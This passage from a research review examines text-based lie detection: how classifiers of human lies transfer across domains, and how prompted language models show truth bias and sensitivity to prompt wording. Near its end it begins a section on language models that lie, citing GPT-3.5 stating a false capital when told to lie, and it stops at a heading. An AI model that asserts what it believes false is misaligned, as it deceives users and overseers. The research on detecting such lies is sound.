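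The experiment included a language model that an earlier study had trained on opinions, memories and plans. The model had labelled 79 per cent of texts in those collections correctly, but it labelled only 56 per cent of the new accounts correctly. Its accuracy on truths was still 76 per cent, but its accuracy on lies fell from 78 to 35 per cent. Loconte and Kleinberg argue that the mixture of truth and lies caused the drop, because a model that had overfitted to its training data should also have become worse at recognising truths. This argument is weak, because a program that labelled a random 76 per cent of texts honest would also be right about 76 per cent of the truths, and about 24 per cent of the lies.

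Training on the new accounts helped somewhat. In the study, later published in a journal as *Examining embedded lies through computational text analysis* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B did best, reaching 64 per cent, while a classifier based on word counts reached 55 per cent. Llama was right slightly more often about accounts with a larger share of lies, as one would expect if truthful passages make lies harder to detect.

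Even the 64 per cent may not come entirely from lying. The instructions for the false version gave people a goal, such as getting the job or avoiding the fine, while those for the true version only asked for an accurate account. A classifier could learn to recognise accounts written to achieve a goal, which honest job applicants also write.

The direction of the cues also changed with the event. Words about space, movement and time were more common in true accounts of job interviews (by 0.44 standard deviations) but in false accounts of speeding fines (by 0.80). References to other people were more common in true accounts of cheating on an exam and in false accounts of a break-up. The paper's tables disagree about the direction of some effects, such as the one for length. But these reversals all come from the same table, so the cues would still change direction between events even if every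 sign in that table were wrong.

### Three explanations

One possible explanation is that text contains no general signal of deception. The best evidence for this is DeFaBel and the way cues change direction between corpora. But DeFaBel covers only one kind of writing and could have missed faint effects, so this evidence doesn't show that wording never reveals a lie.

Another possibility is that lies have a weak general signal, which is usually outweighed by the effects of topic, genre and the writer's goals. This fits the meta-analysis, which found small average effects mostly in the predicted directions. A typical effect of 0.2 standard deviations would be easy to miss when the effect for "I" ranges from 0.70 in one direction to 0.85 in the other. But many of the pooled studies may have had confounds of their own, and averaging over studies doesn't remove a confound that they share. A general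 signal should also appear in the predicted direction in carefully controlled corpora, but the difference in length between the DeFaBel essays goes the opposite way.

The signals may also depend on the type of lie. Someone who denies driving a car has to explain where they were, while someone who exaggerates their work experience does not, so words about place and time would plausibly behave differently. The two sets of opinion essays also share several cues, including length and the use of "I", but the researchers collected both sets in very similar ways, so the shared cues could come from the procedure. The cues disappear in the DeFaBel essays, which also reverse the writer's real view. The explanation therefore holds only if a false argument about camels is a different type of lie from a false argument about abortion, which is plausible but makes the types very narrow.

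Lies seem most likely to carry both a weak general signal and signals specific to each kind of lie, but researchers can't confirm this from existing corpora because the type of lie and the method of collection nearly always change together. Training on more varied lies should improve transfer if there is a general signal, but where the signals are specific, a classifier needs labelled examples of the kind of lie it is meant to catch.

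## Attempts to make a classifier work on new kinds of text

Researchers have tried several ways to make lie classifiers transfer better. They differ in how much material they need from the new domain.

| Repair | What it changes | What it needs from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | The classifier trains on several domains at once | Nothing |
| Modelling the domain | The model has separate terms for domain and deception | The domain of each text, and some unlabelled texts |
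| Choosing the nearest corpus | The training corpus | Unlabelled texts |
| Domain-adversarial training | The features, which should no longer reveal the domain | Unlabelled texts |
| Adding target examples | The training data | Labelled truths and lies |

A more powerful model seems to help only a little. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, analysed 3,653 classifiers from 25 years of research. Adjusting for other differences between studies, they predict an accuracy of 79.9 per cent for older statistical methods, 83.4 for transformers such as BERT and 78.7 for large language models. They also predict an accuracy of 81.1 per cent for classifiers tested by cross-validation and 76.4 for those tested on a different dataset. This drop is small compared with those in earlier sections, but a "different dataset" can be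 a new sample for the same task. The predictions average over datasets with unequal shares of lies, so guessing would not give 50 per cent accuracy.

### Pooling several domains

In *Cross-domain deception detection using support vector networks* (2016), Hernández-Castañeda, Calvo and colleagues merged the hotel reviews of Ott and colleagues, the smaller DeRev corpus of book reviews, and American essays on abortion, the death penalty and best friends. Their best features recorded which words a text contains and which of 600 automatically generated topics it touches on. With these features, a linear support vector machine scored between 80.0 and 94.9 per cent when trained and tested on one corpus at a time, and 76.3 per cent in cross-validation on the merged collection. The single-corpus scores average 89 per cent when weighted by corpus size, so pooling lowered the score by about 13 points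 even though every domain was in the training data.

They then held out each corpus in turn and trained on the other four. The same method scored 50.6 per cent on hotel reviews, 55.0 on the death penalty, 57.5 on abortion, 59.3 on book reviews and 64.0 on best friends, an average of 57.3. The paper's conclusion gives a range of 53.8 to 64 per cent, but this uses whichever of 14 combinations of features and classifiers scored highest on each corpus. The researchers also chose the number of topics by average accuracy on these test corpora, so the results are probably somewhat too high.

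Panda and Levitan ran a similar test with their five collections, using texts held back from the training collections to decide when to stop training. Training on four collections and testing on the fifth averaged 51.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 for training on a single collection chosen at random.

A classifier trained on several domains together can do well on them by learning a separate rule for each. When Panda and Levitan fine-tuned BERT on hotel reviews and news together, its representations formed two clusters for each domain, one mostly truthful and one mostly deceptive. *A Domain-Independent Holistic Approach to Deception Detection* (Shahriar, Mukherjee and Gnawali, 2021) infers a "universal pattern of deception" partly from an accuracy of 93.42 per cent after training on fake news, rumours and spam together. Panda and Levitan's result is a reason to doubt that pattern.

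### Separating the domain from the lie

Li, Ott and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, looked for cues that hold across reviews of hotels, restaurants and doctors. Customers wrote the honest reviews. Mechanical Turk workers wrote some of the fakes, and employees and doctors wrote others. Fourteen hotel employees each wrote ten reviews praising their own hotel and ten criticising a competitor, and 15 doctors wrote 32 fake reviews of themselves.

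A support vector machine trained on the words of Chicago hotel reviews correctly classified 79.9 per cent of New York hotel reviews, 78.5 per cent of restaurant reviews and 55.0 per cent of doctor reviews. When trained on LIWC categories or parts of speech instead, it labelled nearly every doctor review deceptive. Li and colleagues suggest that doctor reviews in general contain more of the features that indicate deception in hotel reviews.

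They tried to correct for this with SAGE, a model that gives each word or feature *w* a probability proportional to

exp(*m* + *η*_sentiment + *η*_domain + *η*_source)

Here *m* is the background frequency of *w*, and each *η* raises or lowers it. The source is a customer, a paid worker or an employee. The full model also has terms for combinations of these factors. Suppose fake hotel reviews use "I" more than honest ones, and all doctor reviews use it a lot. The support vector machine will then classify most doctor reviews as fake. SAGE can attribute the extra use of "I" to the domain, so a doctor review must use "I" even more to look fake.

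With LIWC categories as features, SAGE classified 64.7 per cent of the doctor reviews correctly, compared with 52.1 per cent for the support vector machine. A classifier trained on the words of doctor reviews scored 74.5 per cent. SAGE's result is one of the better ones among attempts to make a classifier work on new kinds of text, but the doctor reviews were not wholly new to it. SAGE needs as input the fact that a review is about a doctor, and it needs some doctor reviews to estimate what is normal for them. The 64.7 per cent is also the best of six results on these reviews, and SAGE scored only 52.0 per cent with words as features.

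The transfer test used only the paid workers' fakes, so the classifier may have learned to recognise paid workers in all three domains. The employees' reviews make this more plausible. In the hotel domain, a classifier separated employees' fakes from workers' fakes with 76.2 per cent accuracy, although both are deceptive. The workers used fewer nouns and adjectives than customers, but employees praising their own business used more. The employees also included plenty of spatial detail, presumably because they knew the building. Li and colleagues found that exaggerated sentiment and frequent use of "I" were more general cues. But "I" is associated with honesty in the smaller DeRev corpus, so even this cue does not hold for all reviews.

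### Choosing the nearest corpus

If transfer works better between similar domains, it might help to train on the corpus most like the target. Panda and Levitan defined five measures of distance between domains. The simplest compares their vocabularies, *V*_S for the source and *V*_T for the target:

distance = 1 − |*V*_S ∩ *V*_T| / |*V*_S ∪ *V*_T|

Suppose the source text is "the room was clean and quiet" and the target text is "the doctor was kind and patient". They share three of their nine different words ("the", "was" and "and"), so the distance is 1 − 3/9 ≈ 0.67. The distance is 0 when the vocabularies are identical and 1 when they have no words in common.

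The table shows each measure's correlation with BERT's accuracy over the 20 pairs of different domains. If distance predicts poor transfer, the correlation should be negative.

| Distance based on | Needs target labels | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | No | −0.25 |
| Frequencies of the 1,000 commonest words | No | −0.36 |
| Word weights of classifiers trained on each domain | Yes | −0.27 |
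| Average sentence representation, four versions | No | −0.09 to −0.52 |
| Similarities between word representations | No | 0.10 |

Only the correlation of −0.52 is statistically significant, and with eight correlations, at least one had a fair chance of looking significant by accident. The accuracies also vary little, since most are close to 50 per cent. Even the highest, 62.0 per cent from news to PolitiFact, is below the trivial baseline.

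Panda and Levitan nevertheless report that choosing the nearest source raises average accuracy to 55.0 per cent, from 51.1 for a random choice. This gain seems to come from a table that swaps sources and targets. For example, the table gives 62.0 per cent as the best possible accuracy with fake news as the target, but no classifier they trained only on a different collection scored above 58.2 on fake news. The 62.0 is the score for training on fake news and testing on PolitiFact. The other columns have the same problem. With the swap corrected, the nearest source gives an average of 49 or 52 per cent, depending on which of two tied scores belongs to the nearest source for PolitiFact. A random choice gives 51 per cent, so the method probably gains nothing on these collections.

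### Hiding the domain from the classifier

Domain-adversarial training is meant to make texts from different domains look alike to the classifier. It uses three networks: an encoder that turns each text into a list of features, a label classifier that uses these features to predict whether the text is deceptive, and a discriminator that uses them to predict the text's domain. The label classifier is trained on labelled source texts, but the discriminator can be trained on any text whose domain is known.

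The discriminator learns to recognise the domain, and the encoder learns to prevent this while still helping the label classifier. The usual method is gradient reversal. A gradient measures how much an error changes when a number in the network changes, and training normally moves each number in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the discriminator's gradient before it reaches the encoder. For a number *θ* in the encoder, the update is

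*θ* ← *θ* − *μ*(∂*L*_label/∂*θ* − *r* ∂*L*_domain/∂*θ*)

where *L*_label and *L*_domain are the errors of the label classifier and the discriminator, *μ* is the step size and *r* is the strength of the reversal. If the two gradients are 0.2 and 0.5 and *r* is 0.46, the bracket is 0.2 − 0.23 = −0.03, so *θ* increases. This slightly worsens the label classifier but worsens the discriminator more.

The method can remove features such as "bathroom", which reveal that a text is a hotel review. It doesn't help when a cue indicates lying in one domain and truth in the other, as "I" does between the hotel reviews and the older book reviews. If "I" is equally common in both domains, it doesn't help identify the domain, so training doesn't push the encoder to remove it. The label classifier then learns the rule for hotel reviews, which is the reverse of the rule for book reviews. In terms of the transfer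 bound from the previous section, the method reduces *d* but can leave *λ* as large as before. Labelled texts from several source domains can reveal a cue that reverses between those domains, but not one that reverses only in the target.

Hiding the domain also causes errors when the share of lies differs between domains. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier will flag the same share of texts in each. A classifier that flags half the texts in a balanced source corpus would also flag half the messages in Diplomacy, where 5 per cent are lies. At least 45 per cent of all messages would be wrongly flagged.

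The recent experiments with this method use video and sound. Lin, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, combined adversarial training with three other ways of aligning domains. Accuracy rose from 54.92 to 60.43 per cent, and gradient reversal accounted for 1.8 points of the gain. The best version gave the adversarial part a small weight. When they gave it ten times the weight of the other parts, the whole gain disappeared.

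In this experiment, Lin and colleagues trained on unlabelled clips from the target domain and compared settings by their accuracy on it. The target clips also came from held-back parts of the two corpora that supplied the training data, so the domain was hardly new. In a separate test with real-life trials as the source and *Box of Lies* as the target, accuracy rose from 55.45 to 63.37 per cent. These scores are consistent with a test set of 101 clips, which would mean a gain of eight correctly classified clips.

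Lin and colleagues developed their method for a challenge whose organisers, in *SVC 2025* (2025), call general performance across domains unsatisfactory. *DeceptionX* (2026) describes a newer system, also for video, that explains its verdicts. After training on two datasets, it usually outperformed specialised detectors on a third. The third dataset wasn't used for training, but the developers may have used it when choosing the system's settings.

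### Adding labelled examples from the target

Labelled examples from the new domain help much more. Panda and Levitan added a third of the target collection's training texts to another collection, and then all of them. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four possible source collections. The last column shows its accuracy after training on the target alone.

| Target | Texts in a third of the training set | No target texts | A third | All | All, without the source |
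|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | About 420 | 50.3 | 78.2 | 87.1 | 90.9 |
| News | About 260 | 51.5 | 69.6 | 74.9 | 78.6 |
| Essays | About 105 | 48.8 | 57.5 | 62.8 | 61.3 |
| One-sentence statements | About 1,890 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 62.9 | 64.2 |

Adding about 420 labelled hotel reviews, a third of the target texts, to the training data raised accuracy by 28 points, but transfer from the source collection may have contributed little to this gain. When all the target texts were used, adding a source collection lowered accuracy in three of the four domains. Panda and Levitan don't report training on a third of the target texts alone, so the source may not have helped there either. They also didn't test smaller amounts, so their results don't show whether 20 or 50 examples would help.

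Collecting hundreds of verified lies is often the hardest part of building a classifier, and someone who has them may not need the old corpus. Examples of the new kind of text also have their own confounds. The added hotel reviews let the classifier relearn how to tell paid workers from TripAdvisor users, which doesn't help on a real website.

### The case for a universal signal

Verma, Dershowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-Independent Deception*, argue that researchers have given up on general cues to deception too early. They note that an influential survey, which found no general stylistic trace of deception, covered only 17 papers, 15 of them involving the same nine authors. It also missed the meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues, which found small effects. Most earlier studies also examined only one form of deception at a time, so they were unlikely to reveal what different forms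 have in common. These criticisms are fair and make the survey's conclusion less certain.

Verma and colleagues also offer positive evidence from five domains: product reviews, job scams, phishing emails, political statements and fake news. They selected the features that best separated the two classes in each domain and found 17 that were useful in all five, including "and", "in", "is", "of", "on" and "the". These words are not tied to a topic, which is encouraging. But the selection was based on how much a feature helped separate the classes, regardless of which class it indicated. A word that indicates deception in phishing emails and honesty in reviews would count as shared, although it would make a classifier trained on one less accurate on the other.

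In a second experiment, Verma and colleagues trained 100 transformers on all five domains with different settings. Models that did well on one domain tended to do well on the others, which the researchers consider strong support for universal signals. A simpler explanation is that some settings make a model better at learning anything, in which case the same pattern could appear with five unrelated tasks.

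Verma and colleagues tested transfer more directly by training models on one domain and testing them on another. In 10 of the 20 pairs, the average F1 was significantly higher than a coin flip would get, and in eight it was clearly lower. Models trained on fake news beat the coin flip on all four other domains. However, calling every text deceptive also beats a coin flip on F1. About 40 per cent of the phishing corpus is deceptive, so a coin flip gets 0.44 there and flagging every email gets 0.57. Four of the ten successes were on job scams, where only 4 per cent of the listings are fraudulent and an F1 above 0.08 is enough. Verma and colleagues report significance levels for these tests but not the F1 scores, so the successes could have come from flagging many texts as deceptive. They call the results mixed and conclude that both universal and domain-specific signals exist.

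Even a classifier that works across these domains might not be detecting deception. Verma and colleagues define an act as deceptive if a full and truthful explanation would make its target less likely to comply, and they regard persuasion as fundamental to deception. Phishing emails, job scams and fake reviews all try to get the reader to do something, but so do honest advertisements and charity appeals. A detector trained on phishing could therefore work on job scams by recognising pressure and promises. To test this, researchers could run it on honest messages that urge quick action, such as a bank's genuine fraud warnings. The DeFaBel essays come close to testing the reverse, whether classifiers can detect deception when honest and deceptive writers are equally trying to persuade. Classifiers performed near chance on those essays.

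The labels are another problem, since people who make false political statements or share false news may be sincere. *Deception Detection with Feature-Augmentation by soft Domain Transfer* (2023) also looks for knowledge that transfers between phishing, news and tweets. It counts rumours as deceptive, although a rumour can be true and the person spreading it may believe it. Such corpora may have unreliability in common rather than an intention to mislead.

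Shared topics and sources can also make transfer look better than it is. Fake news and political statements both concern politics, and a classifier may recognise particular publishers or senders. Verma and colleagues removed email metadata and the names of news sources to reduce this risk, but a publisher's style is harder to remove. Transfer is difficult even within fake news, one of their five domains. *Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection* compared four corpora and found that performance fell by 20 per cent from one corpus to another, and that the most important features differed between them.

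## Large language models as judges of human lies

Researchers use large language models to detect lies in two ways. They fine-tune a model on labelled truths and lies, as in the earlier experiments with RoBERTa, or they prompt a model with a text and ask whether the writer is lying. A fine-tuned model learns the peculiarities of its corpus along with anything general about lying. A prompted model doesn't have this problem, but it has to rely on what it learned from ordinary text, including popular beliefs about how liars talk.

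Averages that combine prompted and fine-tuned models can mislead. A 2026 meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues estimates that lie classifiers of all types are right 74.4 per cent of the time on data split evenly between lies and truths. It found large language models slightly less accurate than older methods, possibly because most studies had prompted them instead of fine-tuning them. But its 511 results for large language models come from only 12 reports, and the literature search ended in March 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

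### Fine-tuning on opinions, memories and plans

Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Google's FLAN-T5 on three collections of English texts:

- 2,500 opinions on five topics, half of them false (the English part of DecOp)
- 5,506 accounts of personal experiences, about half of them invented
- 1,640 statements about plans, 857 of them false

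They tried the "small" and "base" versions of FLAN-T5, neither of which is large by current standards. The base version has about 250 million adjustable numbers, twice as many as the RoBERTa model described earlier.

The study had three parts. In the first, the researchers trained and tested the model on one collection at a time, with ten-fold cross-validation. In the second, they trained it on two whole collections and tested it on the remaining one. In the third part, they merged all three collections and used cross-validation again. They never put the same person's opinions in both training and test data.

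The table shows accuracies in per cent. The "word counts" column is for a logistic regression trained on the same collection, and the last three columns are for the base version of FLAN-T5.

| Test texts | Always the most common label | Word counts | Same collection | All three collections | Other two collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 50.0 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| Memories | 50.3 | 57.6 | 80.6 | 79.9 | 54.2 |
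| Plans | 52.3 | 67.1 | 71.5 | 72.3 | 55.7 |

FLAN-T5 did well on texts from collections it had trained on, although its scores may be slightly too high because the researchers used test accuracy to decide how long to train. On opinions, it beat an earlier transformer's average of 65.2 per cent by 17 points. A classifier based on word counts also beat the earlier transformer, by 11 points, so much of FLAN-T5's gain probably came from training on all five topics at once, which the earlier study had not done.

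FLAN-T5's advantage over word counts was largest for memories. In that collection, the researchers gave the liars a topic to invent a story about, while honest writers described something that had happened to them. It may partly have learned to recognise stories written around a supplied topic.

Loconte and colleagues describe the results in the last column as chance, which is true only for opinions. The other two collections are large enough that 54.2 and 55.7 per cent are reliably better than always giving the most common label. These gains are still tiny, less than a fifth of the model's gains when it trained on the test collection itself.

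Some cues suggested honesty in one collection and lying in another, which would make transfer difficult. Concrete words were the strongest sign of honesty in statements about plans and the strongest sign of lying in opinions. Truths were longer than lies among opinions and memories, but shorter among plans. "I" and "we" indicated honesty in opinions and lying in the other two collections.

### Why success on merged data is not transfer

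FLAN-T5 was right 79.3 per cent of the time on the three merged collections. The training and test texts both came from these collections, so the model wasn't tested on a new kind of text. Loconte and colleagues still took the result as evidence that language models can generalise when they train on several contexts.

It could also learn a separate rule for each collection, as BERT seemed to do with hotel reviews and news. The collections are easy to tell apart, since the average memory has 255 words and the average plan 50, and the opinions are about topics like abortion. If three separately trained models each labelled their own collection, their combined accuracy in per cent would be

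(2,500 × 82.60 + 5,506 × 80.61 + 1,640 × 71.52) / 9,646 = 79.6

This is slightly higher than the merged model's score. The merged model may have learned something common to all three kinds of lie, but its accuracy isn't evidence that it did.

A larger model didn't help with transfer either. Going from the small to the base version raised accuracy on the merged data from 75.5 to 79.3 per cent, but average accuracy on an unseen collection fell from 54.6 to 53.1 per cent. A FLAN-T5 model trained on these three collections later classified only 56 per cent of Loconte and Kleinberg's mostly true accounts correctly.

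Miah and colleagues fine-tuned much larger models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), and compared them with RoBERTa. All figures are percentage accuracies from cross-validation within one dataset, with only the words as input.

| Dataset | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 88.1 | 92.3 | 90.3 |
| Miami interviews about liked and disliked people | 67.9 | 57.7 | 66.6 |
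| Real-life trials | 76.3 | 69.6 | 75.2 |

The larger models were better only on the hotel reviews, where confounds make high scores easier to reach.

### Asking a model whether the writer is lying

Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and chatbots. People were right 50 to 53 per cent of the time and called 59 to 64 per cent of the texts truthful, depending on how the question was asked. The chatbots called 67 to 99 per cent of the texts truthful.

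*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) ran a similar test with eight newer models on 200 of the hotel reviews, half of them fake. It used a neutral prompt that asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, a second that warned that the text might be deceptive, and a third that gave the true share of deceptive texts, 50 per cent. Some of the models were reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering.

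Each cell in the table gives the percentage of truths recognised, followed by the percentage of lies recognised. The first row shows the earlier chatbots, which judged other kinds of text as well as hotel reviews.

| Judge | Neutral question | Warned of deception | Told that half are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in the earlier study | 99.8 / 1.1 | 98.8 / 4.5 | 78.0 / 44.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.0 / 10.0 | 98.0 / 12.0 | 97.0 / 27.0 |
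| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 86.0 / 53.0 | 38.5 / 80.5 | 52.0 / 74.0 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 75.0 / 59.0 | 74.0 / 75.0 | 74.0 / 60.0 |

The figures for GPT-4.1 and Claude follow from their published accuracy and share of truthful verdicts. When half the texts are honest,

truths recognised = accuracy + share called truthful − 0.5

and the share of lies recognised is twice the accuracy minus this number.

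A strong truth bias can hide whatever skill a judge has. If a judge calls a small share *s* of an evenly divided set deceptive, its accuracy can't exceed 0.5 + *s*, even if every accusation is correct. With the neutral question, the earlier chatbots called 0.6 per cent of the texts deceptive, so they could not have scored above about 51 per cent. When told that half the texts were deceptive, they had a balanced accuracy of 61 per cent, so they evidently had some ability to tell lies from truths that the neutral question didn't reveal.

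Claude's results show how much the wording of a prompt can matter. It labelled two-thirds of the reviews truthful when given the neutral question, but 71 per cent of the same reviews deceptive when given a warning. Its accuracy fell from 69.5 to 59.5 per cent with the warning.

o3 had the highest accuracy, 74.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 68 to 81. It did clearly better than the earlier chatbots and the best of Ott and colleagues' three students, who was right 62 per cent of the time on a different sample. A simple classifier trained on this corpus reaches roughly 90 per cent, but some of its advantage comes from confounds.

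Barkett and colleagues compared each reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same company. The reasoning model was more accurate in eight of nine comparisons, and reasoning models averaged 63 per cent accuracy, against 56 per cent for ordinary ones. But reasoning didn't reliably reduce truth bias. With every prompt, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 classified more reviews as truthful than its ordinary counterpart, V3. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini detected only 7 per cent of the fakes when asked the neutral question.

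The researchers connect truth bias with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. This seems doubtful, since none of the three prompts expressed an opinion that the model could agree with.

Labelled examples in the prompt can also reduce truth bias. Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis tested GPT-3.5 on 150 texts from five corpora. Without examples, nearly all its verdicts were "truthful". Adding one honest and one deceptive example from the same corpus made it less biased and more accurate on some corpora, though a fine-tuned BERT usually still did better. Without examples, GPT-3.5 classified only 7 of 30 court statements, so its accuracy on those 7 would describe a small and possibly unusual part of the data.

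### Trusting in one setting and suspicious in another

David Markowitz and Timothy Levine tested a prompted model on recordings of people, in 12 experiments with more than 19,000 simulated judges. All the judges were the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, with different personas, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*, which reprints the abstract. The large number of judges makes the averages precise, but the judges are not comparable to 19,000 people judging independently.

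In one experiment, the model showed a strong lie bias, recognising 85.8 per cent of lies but only 19.5 per cent of truths. When it judged interrogations about cheating, it called more than three-quarters of the interviewees liars. But when people talked about their feelings towards friends, it called 71.7 per cent of the statements truthful and reached its highest accuracy, 57.7 per cent. If half of those statements were lies, it recognised about 79 per cent of the truths and 36 per cent of the lies.

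One way to understand this reversal is to separate what a judge expects from what it learns from the statement. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a lie after reading = odds before reading × *L*

where *L* is how many times as common the wording is in lies as in truths. Suppose a judge expects 20 per cent of people talking about friends to lie, which means odds of 0.25. Wording that is twice as common in lies raises the odds to 0.5, and the judge still says "truthful". Suppose it expects 75 per cent of people suspected of cheating to lie, which means odds of 3. Wording that is only half as common in lies as in truths lowers the odds to 1.5, and the judge still says "lie". Because wording is weak evidence, the setting decides most of the verdicts.

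Gemini may not compute anything like this internally, but the account would also explain why a warning changed Claude's verdicts on hotel reviews. Gemini 2.0 Flash's verdicts shifted similarly when it could read the earlier chat in Avalon.

### High accuracy from bias alone

According to *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments*, truth bias changes the direction of a judge's errors without improving overall accuracy. This is roughly right for a set with equal numbers of truths and lies, but with any other mix, a bias can raise or lower accuracy a great deal. The table shows how the accuracy of three judges, in per cent, depends on the mix, assuming that each judge's shares of truths and lies correctly recognised stay fixed.

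| Judge | 10% lies | 50% lies | 90% lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier chatbots, neutral question | 89.9 | 50.4 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, lie-biased experiment | 26.1 | 52.7 | 79.2 |
| o3, warned of deception | 74.1 | 74.5 | 74.9 |

The chatbots that miss nearly every lie seem much better than o3 when 10 per cent of the texts are lies, and Gemini seems much better than o3 when 90 per cent are. Only the middle column shows how well each judge can tell truths from lies.

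Markowitz and Levine report that a large language model was 15.9 per cent accurate on one set of interviews with a realistic share of liars, where people had scored above 70 per cent. The model could have scored this low without systematically misreading the interviews, because calling everyone a liar would be right 15 per cent of the time if 15 per cent of the interviewees were lying.

When 90 per cent of the texts have the same label, the meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues predicts that trained classifiers will average 83.6 per cent accuracy, which is lower than the 90 per cent they would get by always giving that label.

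### Stated cues and labelled examples

Miah and colleagues tested whether language models judge lies better when asked to justify their verdicts. They had Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o give either a label alone or a label followed by a justification. Adding a justification occasionally improved performance slightly on interviews and hotel reviews, but lowered it on the trials for all three models. Prompting the models to reason step by step before giving a label worked less well than having them give the label first.

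When Llama cited specific detail as a cue, its verdict was right for 86 per cent of 29 trial clips but only 65 per cent of 1,091 hotel reviews. It cited vagueness in 16 of the Miami interviews, called all 16 deceptive, and was wrong about 11. One honest speaker had talked about a troublesome acquaintance and referred to "that whole reason" without saying what it was. People often talk like this when they are upset or chatting informally.

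The model generated these justifications after the label, so they can't have produced it, and the cues they mention may not have affected it. The justifications do resemble standard psychological theories, in which detail indicates truth and hesitation indicates lying. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) retrieves such theories and gives them to a model before it judges. Since the same cue can indicate truth in one corpus and lying in another, the model would also need to work out which it indicates in the text it is judging.

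Labelled examples can raise scores much more, though partly by making the task easier. Miah and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten examples from the same dataset. It classified 68.4 per cent of the hotel reviews correctly when the examples were chosen at random, and 74.5 per cent when they were the ones most similar to the review being classified. For a fake review, about seven of the ten most similar reviews were also fake, so the labels were themselves evidence of the answer. Only someone with a labelled collection of the same kind of text has this evidence.

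On the trial clips, giving GPT-4o similar labelled examples raised its accuracy from 71.7 to 79.6 per cent. Miah and colleagues divided the clips into four folds but don't mention keeping each speaker's clips in the same fold, so the most similar example may have been another statement by the same person.

### Models that watch the video

Models that process video had little success without fine-tuning. In the experiments by Miah and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT-Video classified exactly half of the Miami interviews correctly when given only the video, and its F1 matched that of giving the same answer every time. It tended to describe speakers as calm and still, even in a clip where human annotators had recorded nods and complex hand movements. One likely reason is that it processes only a few frames per video and misses brief movements.

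Fine-tuned video models do better. *DecepGPT* (2026) describes one that writes a report on the evidence along with its verdict. It beat the best specialised detectors by 3.6 to 5.1 percentage points on three datasets. However, three of the older detectors in the comparison were only 53 to 65 per cent accurate, even after training on the same datasets, so the task remains hard within a single domain. The results of *DeceptionX* on unseen datasets are some evidence that newer models transfer better. But both systems learn from pictures and sound, so an improvement could come from better use of faces and voices and might not carry over to written text.

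### Whether the models had already seen the test texts

Ott and colleagues' hotel reviews have been online since 2011, and Loconte and colleagues found them in about a quarter of the 289 research reports they examined. Barkett and colleagues accept that the reviews were probably in their models' training data. They believe the effect was too small to matter, but did not test this.

Such contamination could help a model in at least two ways. The model may have memorised some of the labels from copies of the dataset. It may also have learned from research papers that the fakes in this corpus tend to mention "Chicago" and "my husband", and it could then use these confounds to identify them.

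A third possibility, which doesn't require any labels, is that a model has seen the honest reviews more often. They first appeared on travel websites, whereas the fakes were written for the researchers and became public only with the dataset. If the model rates familiar text as more credible, it will tend to identify the honest reviews without having learned anything about lying.

The models hadn't memorised all the labels, because even o3 misclassified about a quarter of the reviews. But modest contamination could still matter. If a model had memorised the labels of 30 per cent of the reviews and classified 64 per cent of the others correctly, its accuracy would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.64, or about 75 per cent, which is close to o3's.

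Lies that people wrote after the model's training data was collected make a better test, because the model can't have memorised them. Paraphrasing the reviews would also make memorised text harder to recognise, but it could remove real cues to deception, so a lower score would be hard to interpret. Researchers can also give a model the first half of each review and see whether it reproduces the rest, although a failure doesn't prove that the review wasn't in its training data.

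### Whether more capable models transfer better

There is little sign that more capable fine-tuned models transfer better between kinds of text. The larger FLAN-T5 did no better than the smaller one on unseen datasets, and Llama and Gemma got their good results when they were trained and tested on the same dataset.

Prompted models have improved on hotel reviews, from near chance for the chatbots of 2023 to about 75 per cent for o3 in 2025. But hotel reviews are the corpus that models are most likely to have seen in training, and the one where honest and deceptive texts differ most in ways unrelated to lying. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of a more general ability, though it might be the beginning of one, since nobody trained o3 on labelled reviews for the task. GPT-4o's results raise the same doubt. With labelled examples, it scored 74.5 per cent on hotel reviews and 79.6 on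 trials, some of them famous, but only 55.7 on the Miami interviews, where the same people told both truths and lies. Prompted models also did poorly on the DeFaBel essays, which were too new for most of them to have seen.

All of these models are at least a year and a half old, and current ones are far more capable. A model that is better at detecting contradictions or implausible details may well catch more lies in long accounts. This would help less when an honest and a dishonest writer could produce the same text, such as an essay arguing for a claim, whether or not the writer believes it.

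## Lie detectors tested on language models' own statements

Language models sometimes assert things that they contradict in other circumstances. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3.5, which answered "New York City" when told to lie about the capital of France. Researchers usually call a model's statement a lie if the model believes it to be false, and they define the model's belief as the answer it consistently gives when it has no reason to lie. A wrong answer doesn't count as a lie if the model doesn't know the right one.

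Like classifiers for human lies, detectors for language models' lies often learn from a narrow set of lies and do much worse on others. But the detectors for language models can use more than the words of the statement.

### Judges, follow-up questions and probes

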